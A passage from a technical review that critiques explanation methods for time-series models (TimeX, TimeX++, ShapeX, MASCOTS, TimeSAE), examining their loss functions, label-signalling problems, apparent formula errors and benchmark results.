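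If the surrogate assigns a different label from the original model on 100 of 1,000 heartbeats, then the surrogate's maps for those 100 explain a diagnosis the original model did not give. TimeX users can find these cases by comparing the two labels for each heartbeat.

### Training and running time

TimeX takes minutes to train but then produces explanations very quickly. The table gives the time in seconds to train each method and then explain the whole test set.

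| Method | Activity: training | Activity: 534 series | Seizures: training | Seizures: 2,300 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | none | 102 | none | 358 |
| WinIT | 1,810 | 5,730 | 93.3 | 84.7 |
| TimeX | 580 | 1.04 | 247 | 1.07 |

Dynamask takes about 0.19 seconds to explain each activity series, so TimeX is faster overall, including its training time, after about 3,000 series. For the shorter seizure recordings, it is faster after about 1,600. TimeX would save time for a hospital that wants to explain every heartbeat, but Dynamask would be faster for someone investigating a few surprising predictions. Queen and colleagues did not time integrated gradients, which also needs no training.

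### Built-in methods and the forecasting demonstration

Saliency-guided training is the only competitor that Queen and colleagues class as built-in. During training, it masks the inputs to which the model responds least, to make the model rely more on the others. Producing a saliency map from the trained model still requires a post-hoc method. The method's scores are therefore weak evidence about models that compute an explanation as part of their prediction. The scores also come from a specially trained classifier, whereas TimeX explains an existing one.

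Queen and colleagues did not test the two interpretable forecasters they cite, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and N-BEATS. These models were unsuited to the classification experiments, but they could have been included in the forecasting demonstration, which did not compare TimeX with any other method.

For that demonstration, Queen and colleagues trained a standard transformer on ETTh1, the electricity-transformer data, and used the version of TimeX with squared error in the label loss. The only results are plots of two look-back windows of about 720 time steps, each with a forecast of roughly the next 20. They report no score for the maps and no measure of how closely the surrogate's forecasts matched the original model's.

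In both windows, TimeX marked recent readings as important, which Queen and colleagues expected because the series changes little over time. In the first window, the forecast rises, and TimeX also marked a rising stretch at steps 450 to 485, which Queen and colleagues suggest the forecaster used as a reference. In the second, the forecast begins with a sharp spike, and TimeX marked a low point near step 260 and a spike at steps 475 to 490.

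That is possible, but a window of 720 readings can contain many rises and spikes, so a marked stretch could resemble the forecast by chance. A simple test would be to flatten steps 450 to 485 and see whether the forecast still rises. Li and colleagues later used this kind of test to score NVExplain on the same dataset.

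## TimeX++ and its objections to TimeX

TimeX's maps come from a retrained copy of the original model. TimeX++, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, uses the original model unchanged. A small network fills the gaps in the masked series, and the original model classifies the result.

Liu and colleagues had three objections to TimeX. Training it requires the original model's architecture and weights. The copy trains on masked series, so it can learn to recognise the label from the mask, even if the remaining readings contain no evidence for it. The copy may also behave like the original for different reasons, in which case its explanation does not apply to the original.

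### How a mask can give away the label

TimeX's generator processes the whole heartbeat before choosing which readings to keep. Suppose it keeps only the first reading of every normal beat and only the last reading of every faulty one, though neither reading is related to the fault. Because the surrogate trains alongside the generator, it can learn that a beat with its first reading present is normal. This signalling lets the surrogate give the same label as the original model every time, even though the map shows nothing about the heart.

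In Liu and colleagues' own example, the values of the kept readings reveal the label. Each reading in a series is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is 1 if a fixed reading, say the fourth, is positive, and 0 otherwise. A good explanation would show the fourth reading. A signalling explanation shows any −1 when the label is 1 and any +1 when the label is 0. The series +1, −1, −1, +1 has label 1, so the explanation might be the second reading. Anyone who knows the code can work out the label from that reading, although it has no effect on the label.

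The example is a problem for the information bottleneck, the principle behind TimeX++. It looks for the explanation $X'$ of a series $X$ with label $Y$ that maximises

$$I(Y;X') - \alpha\, I(X;X')$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $\alpha$ sets the price of a longer explanation. In a long series, the good explanation and the signalling one each reveal about one bit of the series, and that bit gives the label. The formula therefore rates them equally.

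Liu and colleagues also object to the second term. A reading measured on a continuous scale can contain unlimited information, so the formula may score many coarse readings higher than a single precise one that determines the label. They replace the first term with a check by the original model and the second with a penalty on the mask.

### Evidence of signalling in other methods

Signalling has occurred in practice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train one network to select inputs and another to predict the label from the selection. One of these methods, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. The selecting network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

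To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with randomly chosen pixels removed, so it could not learn what L2X's choices meant. Given the same single pixels, EVAL-X identified 11.4% of the digits, about the same as guessing.

They also proved that such codes can be the best solution to the training problem. The optimal selection contains at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and each extra feature raises the penalty.

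TimeX trains its generator and surrogate together, which allows signalling, so the objection is reasonable, but the proof does not apply directly to TimeX. At TimeX's usual setting of $r = 0.5$, the penalty does not favour short masks, and about half of the unneeded readings stay in at random, which would corrupt a one-reading code. The surrogate also has to reproduce similarities between series, not only labels. An arbitrary code would be unlikely to score 0.832 on FreqShapes, where the map has to mark the planted spikes. Liu and colleagues do not demonstrate signalling in a TimeX map.

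A partial form of signalling would be harder to notice. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes three random binary inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with 90% probability. If $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with the same probability. An explanation that shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0 seems sensible, but it hides $c$.

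Suppose the explanation shows that $a$ is 1. This value alone makes a label of 1 70% likely, because half the time the label depends on $b$ instead. But the choice to show $a$ reveals that $c$ is 1, which raises the probability to 90%. Puli and colleagues call signalling "encoding", and say that an explanation encodes if the method's choice of which values to show helps to predict the label beyond what the values themselves provide.

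A shop's model could similarly use last week's sales in ordinary weeks and last year's sales in holiday weeks. A map that marked the right sales figures but never the holiday flag would not show why the model switched between them. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, jointly trained methods selected the switching variable in only 24% to 62% of cases. Their own method, REAL-X, always selected it. REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the selecting network.

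Tests for signalling also have weaknesses. A common one, ROAR, removes the selected inputs and retrains a classifier on the rest. Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR can give a signalling explanation the best possible score. EVAL-X never gives a signalling explanation the best score, but it can rank one above an explanation that does not signal. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built explanations of film reviews from words associated with the predicted label, without otherwise using the model. These explanations passed EVAL-X's check. Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty for whatever the selection itself reveals.

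### Returning the series to the original model

TimeX++ generates a binary mask $M$ in the same way as TimeX. A second network, the conditioner $\Psi$, then produces a complete series:

$$\tilde{X} = \Psi(M, X)$$

The original model $f$ classifies both the real series $X$ and the generated series $\tilde{X}$. If the map keeps the evidence and the conditioner fills the gaps with plausible values, the two predictions should agree.

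The original model's weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn to infer the class from which readings a mask keeps. If a mask keeps only the first reading of normal beats and only the last reading of faulty ones, and the gaps contain ordinary background values, nothing in the original model's training would lead it to treat the two kinds of beat differently.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

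$$L = L_{LC} + \alpha L_M + \beta\,(L_{KL} + L_{dr})$$

| Loss | What it compares | Runs the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| Label consistency, $L_{LC}$ | the original's predictions for the real and generated series | yes |
| Mask loss, $L_M$ | keep-probabilities with the target $r$ and with their neighbours | no |
| Distribution loss, $L_{KL}$ | the generated series as a group with the real ones | no |
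| Reference loss, $L_{dr}$ | each generated series with a simply padded one | no |

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 1. The mask loss combines TimeX's mask penalty and connection loss. The label loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $f(X)$ and $f(\tilde{X})$ for the same series so, unlike the loss printed for TimeX, it would rise if the classes were swapped.

For the reference loss, TimeX++ makes a padded series $\tilde{X}^r$ by replacing the removed readings with random noise, as TimeX does, and measures the squared distance to the conditioner's output:

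$$L_{dr} = \frac{1}{T \times D}\sum_{t,d}\big(\tilde{X}_{t,d}-\tilde{X}^r_{t,d}\big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps and $D$ the number of variables. The conditioner cannot predict the noise because it does not receive it as an input. If it minimised only this loss, it would copy the kept readings and fill each gap with the dataset's average for that time step. The distribution loss favours more realistic values than these averages.

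This design only partly meets the objection about access. TimeX++ does not need to copy the original model, so the user does not have to rebuild its architecture. But the published algorithm trains the mask and the conditioner with gradients of the label loss, which pass through the original model. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers can calculate these gradients, but a user of a commercial service that returns only predictions would have to estimate them from many extra queries.

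### Can the conditioner leak the answer?

The conditioner receives the mask and the entire unmasked series, so it can write a removed reading back into the generated series. In the example with random values of +1 and −1, the map could mark the second reading while the conditioner restored the fourth. The original model would then give the right label, although the map did not mark the only reading that mattered.

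The reference loss increases the penalty for this, but not by much. Suppose the heartbeats have a variance of 1 at every time step. Restoring a removed reading then adds about 1/360, or 0.003, to the loss compared with filling in the average. Restoring a whole spike of 43 readings adds about 0.12. A confident wrong label, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 reversed, adds 0.37, so restoring the spike to avoid that error would lower the loss overall.

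Marking a reading as kept can add more to the loss than restoring it without marking it. The mask penalty is printed as a sum over readings, so raising one keep-probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.74 after weighting. If the code instead averages the penalty over 360 readings, the increase is about 0.002, close to the increase from restoring the reading unmarked. The losses don't clearly favour an accurate map in either case. The distribution loss doesn't help, because a series with its removed readings restored looks realistic.

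Hiding the removed readings from the conditioner would not fully solve the problem. The mask could still encode the class, for example by keeping the first reading whenever a beat is normal, and the conditioner could learn to turn that code into a typical normal beat as input to the original model. To prevent this, a developer could follow REAL-X and train the conditioner separately on random masks.

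One of Liu and colleagues' experiments fits this concern. When they removed the reference loss but kept label consistency, the AUPRC fell to 0.194 on FreqShapes, 0.069 on SeqComb-MV and 0.152 on the heartbeats. The last two scores are close to those of random maps. Without the reference loss, nothing stops the conditioner from restoring everything, and the map no longer matters. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the lack of a reference for generating the explanation. One could test these accounts by giving the trained conditioner random masks, or masks that remove every reading. If the original model still gave the same labels, the conditioner would be passing on the answer.

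### A sign error in the mask penalty

Liu and colleagues want a mask that is short and nearly certain, with keep-probabilities close to 0 or 1. They therefore start from an objective that penalises the mask's size and its entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 0.5. They then replace both with TimeX's penalty, the divergence of each keep-probability $p$ from the target $r$. At $r = 0.5$, this divergence is

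$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, 0.5) = \ln 2 - H(p)$$

Minimising it raises the entropy, which is the opposite of what they set out to do:

| Keep-probability | Entropy, the intended penalty | Divergence, the penalty used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

The appendix that derives the penalty does not resolve this. It fixes the average share of readings that the mask keeps, which makes the size penalty a constant, and then chooses $r$ to match that constant. It then equates the result with the divergence, but the entropy has opposite signs in the two expressions, and no choice of $r$ makes them equal for every mask. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues again presented the divergence as a way to make masks sparse and nearly certain, while using $r = 0.5$ for their attribution maps.

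The error affects the justification more than the method, since the experiments used the divergence. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022), which Liu and colleagues cite for the choice of $r$, provides a sounder argument for using the divergence. Its method adds randomness to block irrelevant information, and training then reduces the randomness only where the information helps to predict the label. TimeX's penalty works the same way.

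This affects users because the published algorithm ends by drawing a binary mask from the keep-probabilities. If 43 of a heartbeat's 360 readings matter and the other 317 have keep-probabilities of 0.5, the mask will contain about 158 irrelevant readings, and only about one in five of the marked readings will matter. The keep-probabilities are more informative than the mask.

### Recovering known signals

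For transformer classifiers, TimeX++ had a higher AUPRC than TimeX on all five datasets with a known signal:

| Dataset | TimeX | TimeX++ | TimeX++ without label consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.832 | 0.891 | 0.225 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.712 | 0.847 | not reported |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.688 | 0.759 | 0.095 |
| LowVar | 0.867 | 0.947 | not reported |
| Heartbeats | 0.472 | 0.660 | 0.621 |

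TimeX++ also performed better with the LSTM on SeqComb-MV, where TimeX's training had not converged. It scored 0.405, compared with 0.130 for TimeX and 0.352 for WinIT.

The comparison for the convolutional network (CNN) is less clear. Liu and colleagues report lower scores for TimeX than Queen and colleagues did in 2023 (0.749 against 0.994 on FreqShapes, and 0.640 against 0.784 on the heartbeats). TimeX++ scored 0.913 and 0.673, which is higher than the 2024 scores for TimeX but lower than the 2023 ones. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two sets of TimeX scores.

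### The heartbeat score without the classifier

The last column of the table shows the results after Liu and colleagues removed the label loss. On FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV, the maps became nearly useless. On the heartbeats, the AUPRC fell only from 0.660 to 0.621, still higher than the scores of TimeX and every other method in the 2023 comparison.

But the label loss is the only one that runs the original model. Without it, the remaining losses are the mask loss, which uses only the keep-probabilities, and two others that use only the real, padded and generated series. Using a different heartbeat classifier would not change any of these three losses. Unless the code uses the classifier in a way the published algorithm omits, the maps that scored 0.621 contain no information about it.

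A method can evidently mark the QRS complex well without explaining any model. Using the classifier added only 0.039. Most of TimeX++'s lead over TimeX on this dataset is therefore not evidence that its maps are more faithful.

The reference loss may explain why the maps highlighted the spike. The conditioner can copy any reading the mask keeps and match the padded series exactly. The padded series has random noise in place of each removed reading, and the unavoidable error there equals the dataset's variance at that moment. Keeping a reading therefore lowers the loss most at the moments when heartbeats vary most. If the spikes sit at about the same place in each slice, those moments are probably around the spike.

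This would also explain the other results. In FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV, the signal appears at different positions, so no moment stands out across the dataset. Removing the reference loss reduced the heartbeat score to 0.152, not far above the score of about 0.12 for a random map. Liu and colleagues attribute the good heartbeat result to generated series that stay realistic without leaking the label. That does not explain how a map could describe a classifier that was never used to train it.

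The collapse on FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV shows that the maps there depended on the classifier to find the signal. The scores on these two datasets are therefore better evidence that TimeX++ uses the original model, but they can't show whether the conditioner restored some of the evidence that the mask had removed.

### Removing readings and predicting floods

Liu and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 10% of readings with either averages or zeros on five datasets. The original model's performance fell furthest with TimeX++ in seven of the ten combinations of dataset and replacement value. On the boiler data with averages, for example, the model's AUROC fell to 0.385 with TimeX++ and to 0.563 with TimeX. On the seizure data, however, Dynamask did better than TimeX++ with averages, and TimeX++'s advantage with zeros was only 0.006.

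Some of these figures may be copying errors. With zeros, Dynamask has the same result and standard deviation on the seizure data, to four decimals, as TimeX++ has on the boiler data. TimeX with zeros also has identical results and standard deviations on the two added datasets, which contain sensor readings from semiconductor wafers and from freezers.

A case study used a classifier of flood conditions on the Miami River. Each series covers a week of hourly water levels, rainfall, and gate and pump operations. TimeX++ marked high water levels, open gates and rain, while TimeX's marks were more scattered. Liu and colleagues consider the TimeX++ explanation more sensible because all these factors affect flooding.

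Yet the label depends only on whether the water level at one station exceeded its 95th percentile during that same week. That level is one of the inputs, so a classifier could get every label right from it alone. The classifier may also use the gates and the rain, since they are related to the water level, but their physical importance is not evidence that it does.

### Do the generated series look real?

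Liu and colleagues compared the series TimeX++ generates with real ones to check whether it avoids out-of-distribution inputs. The table gives the KL divergence between the two, where a lower value means a closer match. The other columns give the divergence for simpler ways to fill the gaps, including the random noise that TimeX uses.

| Dataset | Zeros | Averages | Random noise | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
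| FreqShapes | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.399 | 0.325 | 0.498 | 0.060 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.739 | 0.455 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| LowVar | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.976 | 0.538 |

TimeX++ came closest on every dataset, though only by a small margin on LowVar. When measured by maximum mean discrepancy, however, random noise came closer than TimeX++ on SeqComb-UV (0.009 versus 0.078). The choice of measure matters because each reduces the difference between two large groups of series to one number.

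TimeX++ scored only slightly better than TimeX on energy data in *TimeSAE* (2026), a paper that proposes a competing method. The KL divergence was 0.463 for TimeX++ and 0.471 for TimeX, a difference well within the reported uncertainty of 0.03.

Realism also doesn't rule out a leak, because a conditioner that did not apply the mask and returned the original series would match the real data perfectly. A useful result would show both that the generated series are realistic and that the removed readings no longer influence them. One could test for that influence by changing only the removed readings, keeping the mask fixed, and checking whether the generated series changes.

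### Adding counterfactuals

In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues extended TimeX++ to counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an altered series that the original model classifies differently, such as a faulty heartbeat changed until the model calls it normal. Searching over the whole series can produce meaningless noise that happens to change the label. The new version therefore changes only the readings inside a mask:

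$$\tilde{X}_{cf} = X + M \odot E$$

A network computes the changes $E$, and multiplying them by the mask $M$ leaves readings outside the mask unchanged. Zheng and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1 to keep the mask small. During training, they also add variation taken from real examples of the target class, and a loss penalises changes outside the mask.

The table compares the method with four others on heartbeats, when each method had to produce a specified label. Confidence is the average probability the original model gave to that label. The last column averages the size of the change over all readings, including unchanged ones.

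| Method | Label changed as intended | Confidence | Share of readings changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 0.936 | 100% | 0.275 |
| AB-CF | 100% | 0.841 | 70% | 0.189 |
| M-CELS | 23% | 0.242 | 2% | 0.013 |
| CONFETTI | 98% | 0.505 | 29% | 0.080 |
| TimeX++ | 85% | 0.847 | 8% | 0.251 |

TimeX++ changed few readings and usually produced a confident new label, but it failed on 15% of the heartbeats. It did better on the seizure data, where it succeeded 95% of the time and changed 14% of the readings. Once trained, it was also the fastest method. It took 0.075 seconds on one test set of FreqShapes, while AB-CF, the next fastest, took 39 seconds.

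It made large changes to the heartbeats. The average change divided by the share of readings changed is about 3 units per altered reading, more than ten times the figure for CONFETTI. A few readings moved that far could form a spike that no real heart produces, and the original model would again be classifying an out-of-distribution input. Zheng and colleagues measured the realism of the filled-in series for attribution maps, but not that of the counterfactuals.

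The success rate of a counterfactual depends directly on the original model, unlike the heartbeat AUPRC. When Zheng and colleagues removed the label loss, the success rate fell to zero on all three datasets, including the heartbeat dataset. A successful counterfactual shows that changing the masked readings is enough to change the original model's label, whatever happens in the rest of the series.

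Zheng and colleagues conclude that this causally verifies the attribution map. But their algorithm trains the two kinds of explanation in separate modes, with different targets for the mask, so a counterfactual may change different readings from the ones marked on the map. Large changes to some other 8% of the readings might also change the label. A test of the map would change only its highest-ranked readings and compare the success rate with that of equally large changes to the same number of randomly chosen readings.

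## Explaining by patterns and concepts: ShapeX, MASCOTS and TimeSAE

TimeX and TimeX++ score every reading, but the user must work out which pattern the high scores refer to. Even a perfect map does not show which property of a marked stretch mattered, as with the heartbeat's spike. Scattered marks are even harder to interpret, for example when a map highlights the peak of a spike and only one of its sides.

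Three later methods explain predictions in larger units. ShapeX scores whole patterns, MASCOTS swaps patterns until the original model changes its label, and TimeSAE rewrites the series as a few learned concepts. Only TimeSAE has results for forecasting models.

### ShapeX: scoring whole patterns

ShapeX builds on shapelets, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* (2021) defines as the stretches of a series that best represent a class. The wide spike of a bundle branch block could be one. Early methods cut shapelets out of real series, while newer methods learn them, so their shapelets may resemble many real stretches without exactly matching any.

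Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ShapeX*, learn a small set of shapelets for each dataset. ShapeX slides each shapelet along the series and records how well it fits at each time step compared with the others. Training combines three losses:

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda_{match}L_{match} + \lambda_{div}L_{div}$$

The classification loss $L_{cls}$ favours shapelets whose fit predicts the true label. The matching loss $L_{match}$ is the distance between each shapelet and the stretch it fits best. The diversity loss $L_{div}$ is meant to stop the shapelets from duplicating each other, but the printed formula sums $\max(0, \delta - \text{sim}(S_i, S_j))$ over all pairs, where sim is cosine similarity. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the loss is 0 for two identical shapelets and 0.5 for two unrelated ones, so it penalises unrelated shapelets instead of duplicates. The formula would work if sim measured distance,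 and the code may do this, since removing the loss made the maps much worse.

To explain a prediction, ShapeX treats each stretch where a shapelet fits well as a segment and computes a Shapley value for it. It runs the original model on versions of the series that keep some segments and replace everything else with straight lines. To save time, it considers only combinations of segments that are connected in time. It then drops the sign of each Shapley value and divides the result equally among the segment's readings. A pattern that made the label less likely can therefore score as high as one that made it more likely. Readings outside every segment get no score, even if the original model relies on them.

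### How much of the ShapeX map depends on the original model

Huang and colleagues planted patterns in artificial series of 800 time steps. The class depended on either the number of patterns or their type. The patterns were as tall as the background wave or taller. The table gives the AUPRC for transformer classifiers on three of these datasets and on the heartbeats. The last column is for a simplified version that uses the shapelets' fit directly as the map.

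| Data | Best other method | ShapeX | Shapelet fit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns, same height | 0.476 | 0.641 | 0.610 |
| Number of patterns, taller | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.703 |
| Type of pattern, same height | 0.248 | 0.610 | 0.579 |
| Heartbeats | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.698 |

The simplified version beat every competing method on all four datasets. As described, however, it never runs the original model, and its shapelets come from the true labels rather than the original model's predictions. Its maps therefore show which patterns distinguish the classes, regardless of what the original model does. Running the original model raised the AUPRC by about 0.03 on three datasets and by 0.11 on the fourth.

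ShapeX's heartbeat score was almost the same for a transformer (0.723), an LSTM (0.721) and a CNN (0.720), while TimeX's ranged from 0.472 to 0.640. Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to ShapeX preserving true causal relationships. But a map that hardly depends on the classifier would be just as stable, and the three networks do not necessarily use the same evidence.

*ShapeX* says in its abstract that its explanations reveal causes rather than correlations. This is true in the narrow sense that replacing a segment and rerunning the original model measures how that replacement affects the prediction. Dynamask and LIME also alter the input and rerun the model, so this advantage does not come from shapelets.

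An occlusion test is better evidence, and it covers more than 100 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of classification data. Huang and colleagues removed the readings ranked lowest in each map, and the original models kept the highest average AUROC with ShapeX's maps. The test runs the original model, but if that model is accurate, a map of whatever separates the classes would also do well.

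### MASCOTS: checking each change on the original model

*MASCOTS* (Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate to search for counterfactuals. It first describes each series by counting simple patterns. It slides a window along the series, divides the window into two or four parts, and labels each part low, medium or high relative to the rest of the window. For example, a window labelled high, high, medium, low contains a fall. The surrogate, a small neural network, learns to predict the original model's output from the pattern counts.

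To explain a prediction, MASCOTS computes SHAP scores for the surrogate and finds the pattern in the series that most supports the current label. It replaces that pattern with one that counts against the label and runs the original model on the result. If the label stays the same, it repeats the process, up to 20 times. An optional penalty favours replacements that resemble the pattern they replace.

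For each part of the window, the swap should add

$$\delta_i = (q_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\sigma$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the part's standardised average, $q_i$ is the centre of the new level and $\sigma$ is the window's standard deviation. The printed formula also adds the window's mean. If the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, moving a part up by one standard deviation should add 10, but the printed version adds 60. Anyone who reimplements MASCOTS should leave out the mean.

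The surrogate gave the same label as InceptionTime, a neural classifier, on 82% to 100% of series in six univariate datasets. In four multivariate datasets, agreement ranged from 60% to 100%, but InceptionTime's own accuracy was only 24% to 50%. An inaccurate surrogate matters less here than in TsSHAP or TimeX because the method checks the new label with the original model. The surrogate's errors can therefore lead to useless swaps but not to false counterfactuals.

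However, the search often fails. On the univariate data, MASCOTS found a valid counterfactual for only about 41% to 44% of series, as did the competing method Glacier. M-CELS, another competitor, found one for 11%. With the penalty on, MASCOTS left 71% of readings unchanged on average, while Glacier changed every reading at least slightly. On some datasets, the surrogate agreed with InceptionTime on every series, but agreement on real series does not guarantee agreement on altered ones.

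MASCOTS needs neither gradients nor weights, so Płudowski and colleagues could use it on MultiRocket-Hydra, a classifier with non-neural parts that rule out gradient-based methods. To change a heart signal's label from abnormal to normal, MASCOTS made readings 10 to 25 follow the pattern high, high, medium, low and readings 30 to 37 the pattern high, medium, low, low. A doctor can understand this change without interpreting a saliency map, but other changes might also produce a normal label.

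### How TimeSAE rebuilds a series

*TimeSAE* explains classifiers and forecasters with a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from the list. In a sparse autoencoder, training keeps most of these numbers at zero, so only a few describe each input. TimeSAE calls the numbers concepts. For a series $x$,

$$c = \text{JumpReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \tilde{x} = g(c)$$

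where $M$ and $b$ are learned, $c$ is the list of concepts and the decoder $g$ produces the rebuilt series $\tilde{x}$. JumpReLU sets a concept to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. This formula is a simplified version, since the actual encoder has several layers.

TimeSAE has many concepts, and they come without names. On ETTh1, it has about 1,140 concepts for a window of 672 inputs. To name them, a user has to inspect examples or train a separate classifier on labelled examples. Ideally, TimeSAE would reduce 60 days of shop sales to a general level, a weekly cycle and a promotion spike.

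TimeSAE's training minimises

$$L = \|x-\tilde{x}\|^2 + \eta\,\|c\|_0 + \|f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\|^2 + \alpha L_{cc} + \lambda L_{cf}$$

where $f$ is the original model and $\|c\|_0$ is the number of active concepts.

| Loss | What it favours | Runs the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, $\|x-\tilde{x}\|^2$ | a rebuilt series close to the real one | no |
| Sparsity, $\|c\|_0$ | few active concepts | no |
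| Label fidelity, $\|f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\|^2$ | the same prediction from both series | yes |
| Consistency, $L_{cc}$ | recovering the same concepts after decoding a new mixture | no |
| Counterfactual, $L_{cf}$ | similar predictions after the same concept change in different series | yes |

For the consistency loss, TimeSAE combines concepts from different series, decodes the mixture and encodes the result again. This is meant to make the encoder reliable on series unlike those in the training data.

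The counterfactual loss compares predictions by cosine similarity, which ignores their size. For example, a two-day forecast of 10 and 20 has a similarity of 1 with a forecast of 100 and 200. The loss can therefore separate concepts that change the shape of a forecast, but it does not directly train TimeSAE to identify which concept has the larger effect.

*TimeSAE* describes its method as needing only the original model's inputs and outputs, which would make it suitable for TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster accessed through an online interface. Computing the two losses that run $f$ requires only its predictions, but training on them by ordinary gradient descent requires gradients through $f$, as in TimeX++. The paper does not explain how its TimeGPT experiments handled this.

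Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to a forecaster's internal activations instead of its inputs. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) does this for Chronos-T5, a pretrained forecaster, and a separate method also called *TimeSAE* does it for pretrained forecasters in general. In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) reconstructed the hidden states of PatchTST, a transformer forecaster, more accurately than four other sparse autoencoders did. More accurate reconstruction did not always come with concepts that matched physical features of the signal, so they concluded that the meaning of the concepts has to be tested separately. These methods can examine what a forecaster computes, but they need access to its internals.

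### The effect of a concept

A concept can describe the data well even if the original model ignores it. TimeSAE therefore defines a concept's effect as the average change in the original model's prediction when the concept changes from $c_k$ to $c'_k$:

$$\text{CaCE}_f(I_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(c_k = c'_k)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(c_k = c_k)\big]$$

Here $I_k$ is the change, and *do* means setting the concept to a value rather than selecting series that already have it. TimeSAE estimates the effect by changing the concept, rebuilding the series and running the original model on the rebuilt series. If switching off a promotion concept lowers the average sales forecast from 120 to 95, its effect is −25.

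Unlike a TimeX score, this number has a sign and a unit, and it can differ between the days of a forecast. But the concept may combine several patterns. If it adds both a promotion spike and a Saturday peak to the rebuilt series, we cannot tell from its effect which of them changed the forecast.

### Results for classifiers and forecasters

In the main test of faithfulness, the researchers switched off the concepts that TimeSAE considered relevant, rebuilt the series and measured the squared change in the original model's prediction. A higher score is meant to indicate a more faithful explanation. The competing methods include CounTS, a predictor with built-in counterfactual explanations, and StartGrad, which uses masks. The long-jump data record athletes' body positions in 386 jumps, from which the model predicts the distance.

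| Data | Task | Best competitor | TimeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | classification | 1.86 (CounTS) | 1.78 |
| Activity | classification | 2.05 (CounTS) | 2.15 |
| ETTh1 | forecasting | 1.90 (StartGrad) | 2.12 |
| ETTh2 | forecasting | 1.70 (TimeX++) | 2.09 |
| Long jumps | predicting distance | 1.89 (CounTS) | 1.86 |

TimeSAE's lead was clearest in forecasting. It also beat TimeX++ at explaining ETTh1 forecasts by two recent pretrained models, scoring 2.05 to TimeX++'s 1.68 on Chronos 2 and 1.98 to 1.63 on Toto.

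However, the score also rises when TimeSAE rebuilds a series badly. Suppose a model forecasts 120 from the real series, 110 from the rebuilt series and 108 after TimeSAE switches off the relevant concepts. The score is $(120 - 108)^2 = 144$, although switching off the concepts changed the forecast by only 2. Comparing the last two forecasts would avoid this. For a fair comparison between methods, they would also have to remove similar amounts of information, which is hard when one removes concepts and another removes readings.

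To compare TimeSAE with attribution methods, the researchers also derived maps from a mask inside the decoder. The table gives some of the AUPRC scores they report for transformers.

| Method | Heartbeats | Activity | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.788 | 0.827 | 0.694 |
| TimeX | 0.533 | 0.560 | 0.469 |
| TimeX++ | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.814 |
| TimeSAE | 0.950 | 0.998 | 0.836 |

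For all eight methods in the full comparison, the activity score is 1.05 times the heartbeat score, to three decimals, and the ETTh2 score is 0.88 times the heartbeat score, within rounding. Separate experiments on a classifier and a forecaster would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios, so the scores should not count as evidence unless the ratios are explained.

Another problem with the forecasting scores is that AUPRC needs a known signal to compare the map with, and *TimeSAE* does not say what that signal is for ETTh1 or ETTh2. The TimeGPT comparison also uses AUPRC, with TimeSAE scoring 0.711 on ETTh1 and TimeX++ 0.704. *TimeSAE* also lists TimeGPT scores for integrated gradients, which needs gradients, and for TimeX, which needs the original model's weights. Neither method could run on TimeGPT through its interface without a substitute model.

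An experiment that removed one loss at a time suggests that the label fidelity loss matters most. Without it, the AUPRC fell from 0.741 to 0.531 and the faithfulness score from 2.12 to 1.31. This would mean that TimeSAE's maps depend on the original model much more than ShapeX's do. The paper says the experiment used FreqShapes, but the results for the full method are identical to those it gives elsewhere for ETTh1, so it is unclear whether they describe a classifier or a forecaster.

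*TimeSAE* also reports that its explanations hold up better than its competitors' on new kinds of data. The results for training on ETTh1 and testing on ETTh2 give little support for this. TimeSAE's AUPRC fell by 0.10 and its faithfulness score by 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.05 for TimeX++.

### What the order-faithfulness theorem assumes

*TimeSAE* includes a theorem about ranking concepts by their effects. If one concept change has a larger true effect than another, TimeSAE's estimates will put them in the same order, provided the errors are small enough. The proof bounds the error of each estimated effect:

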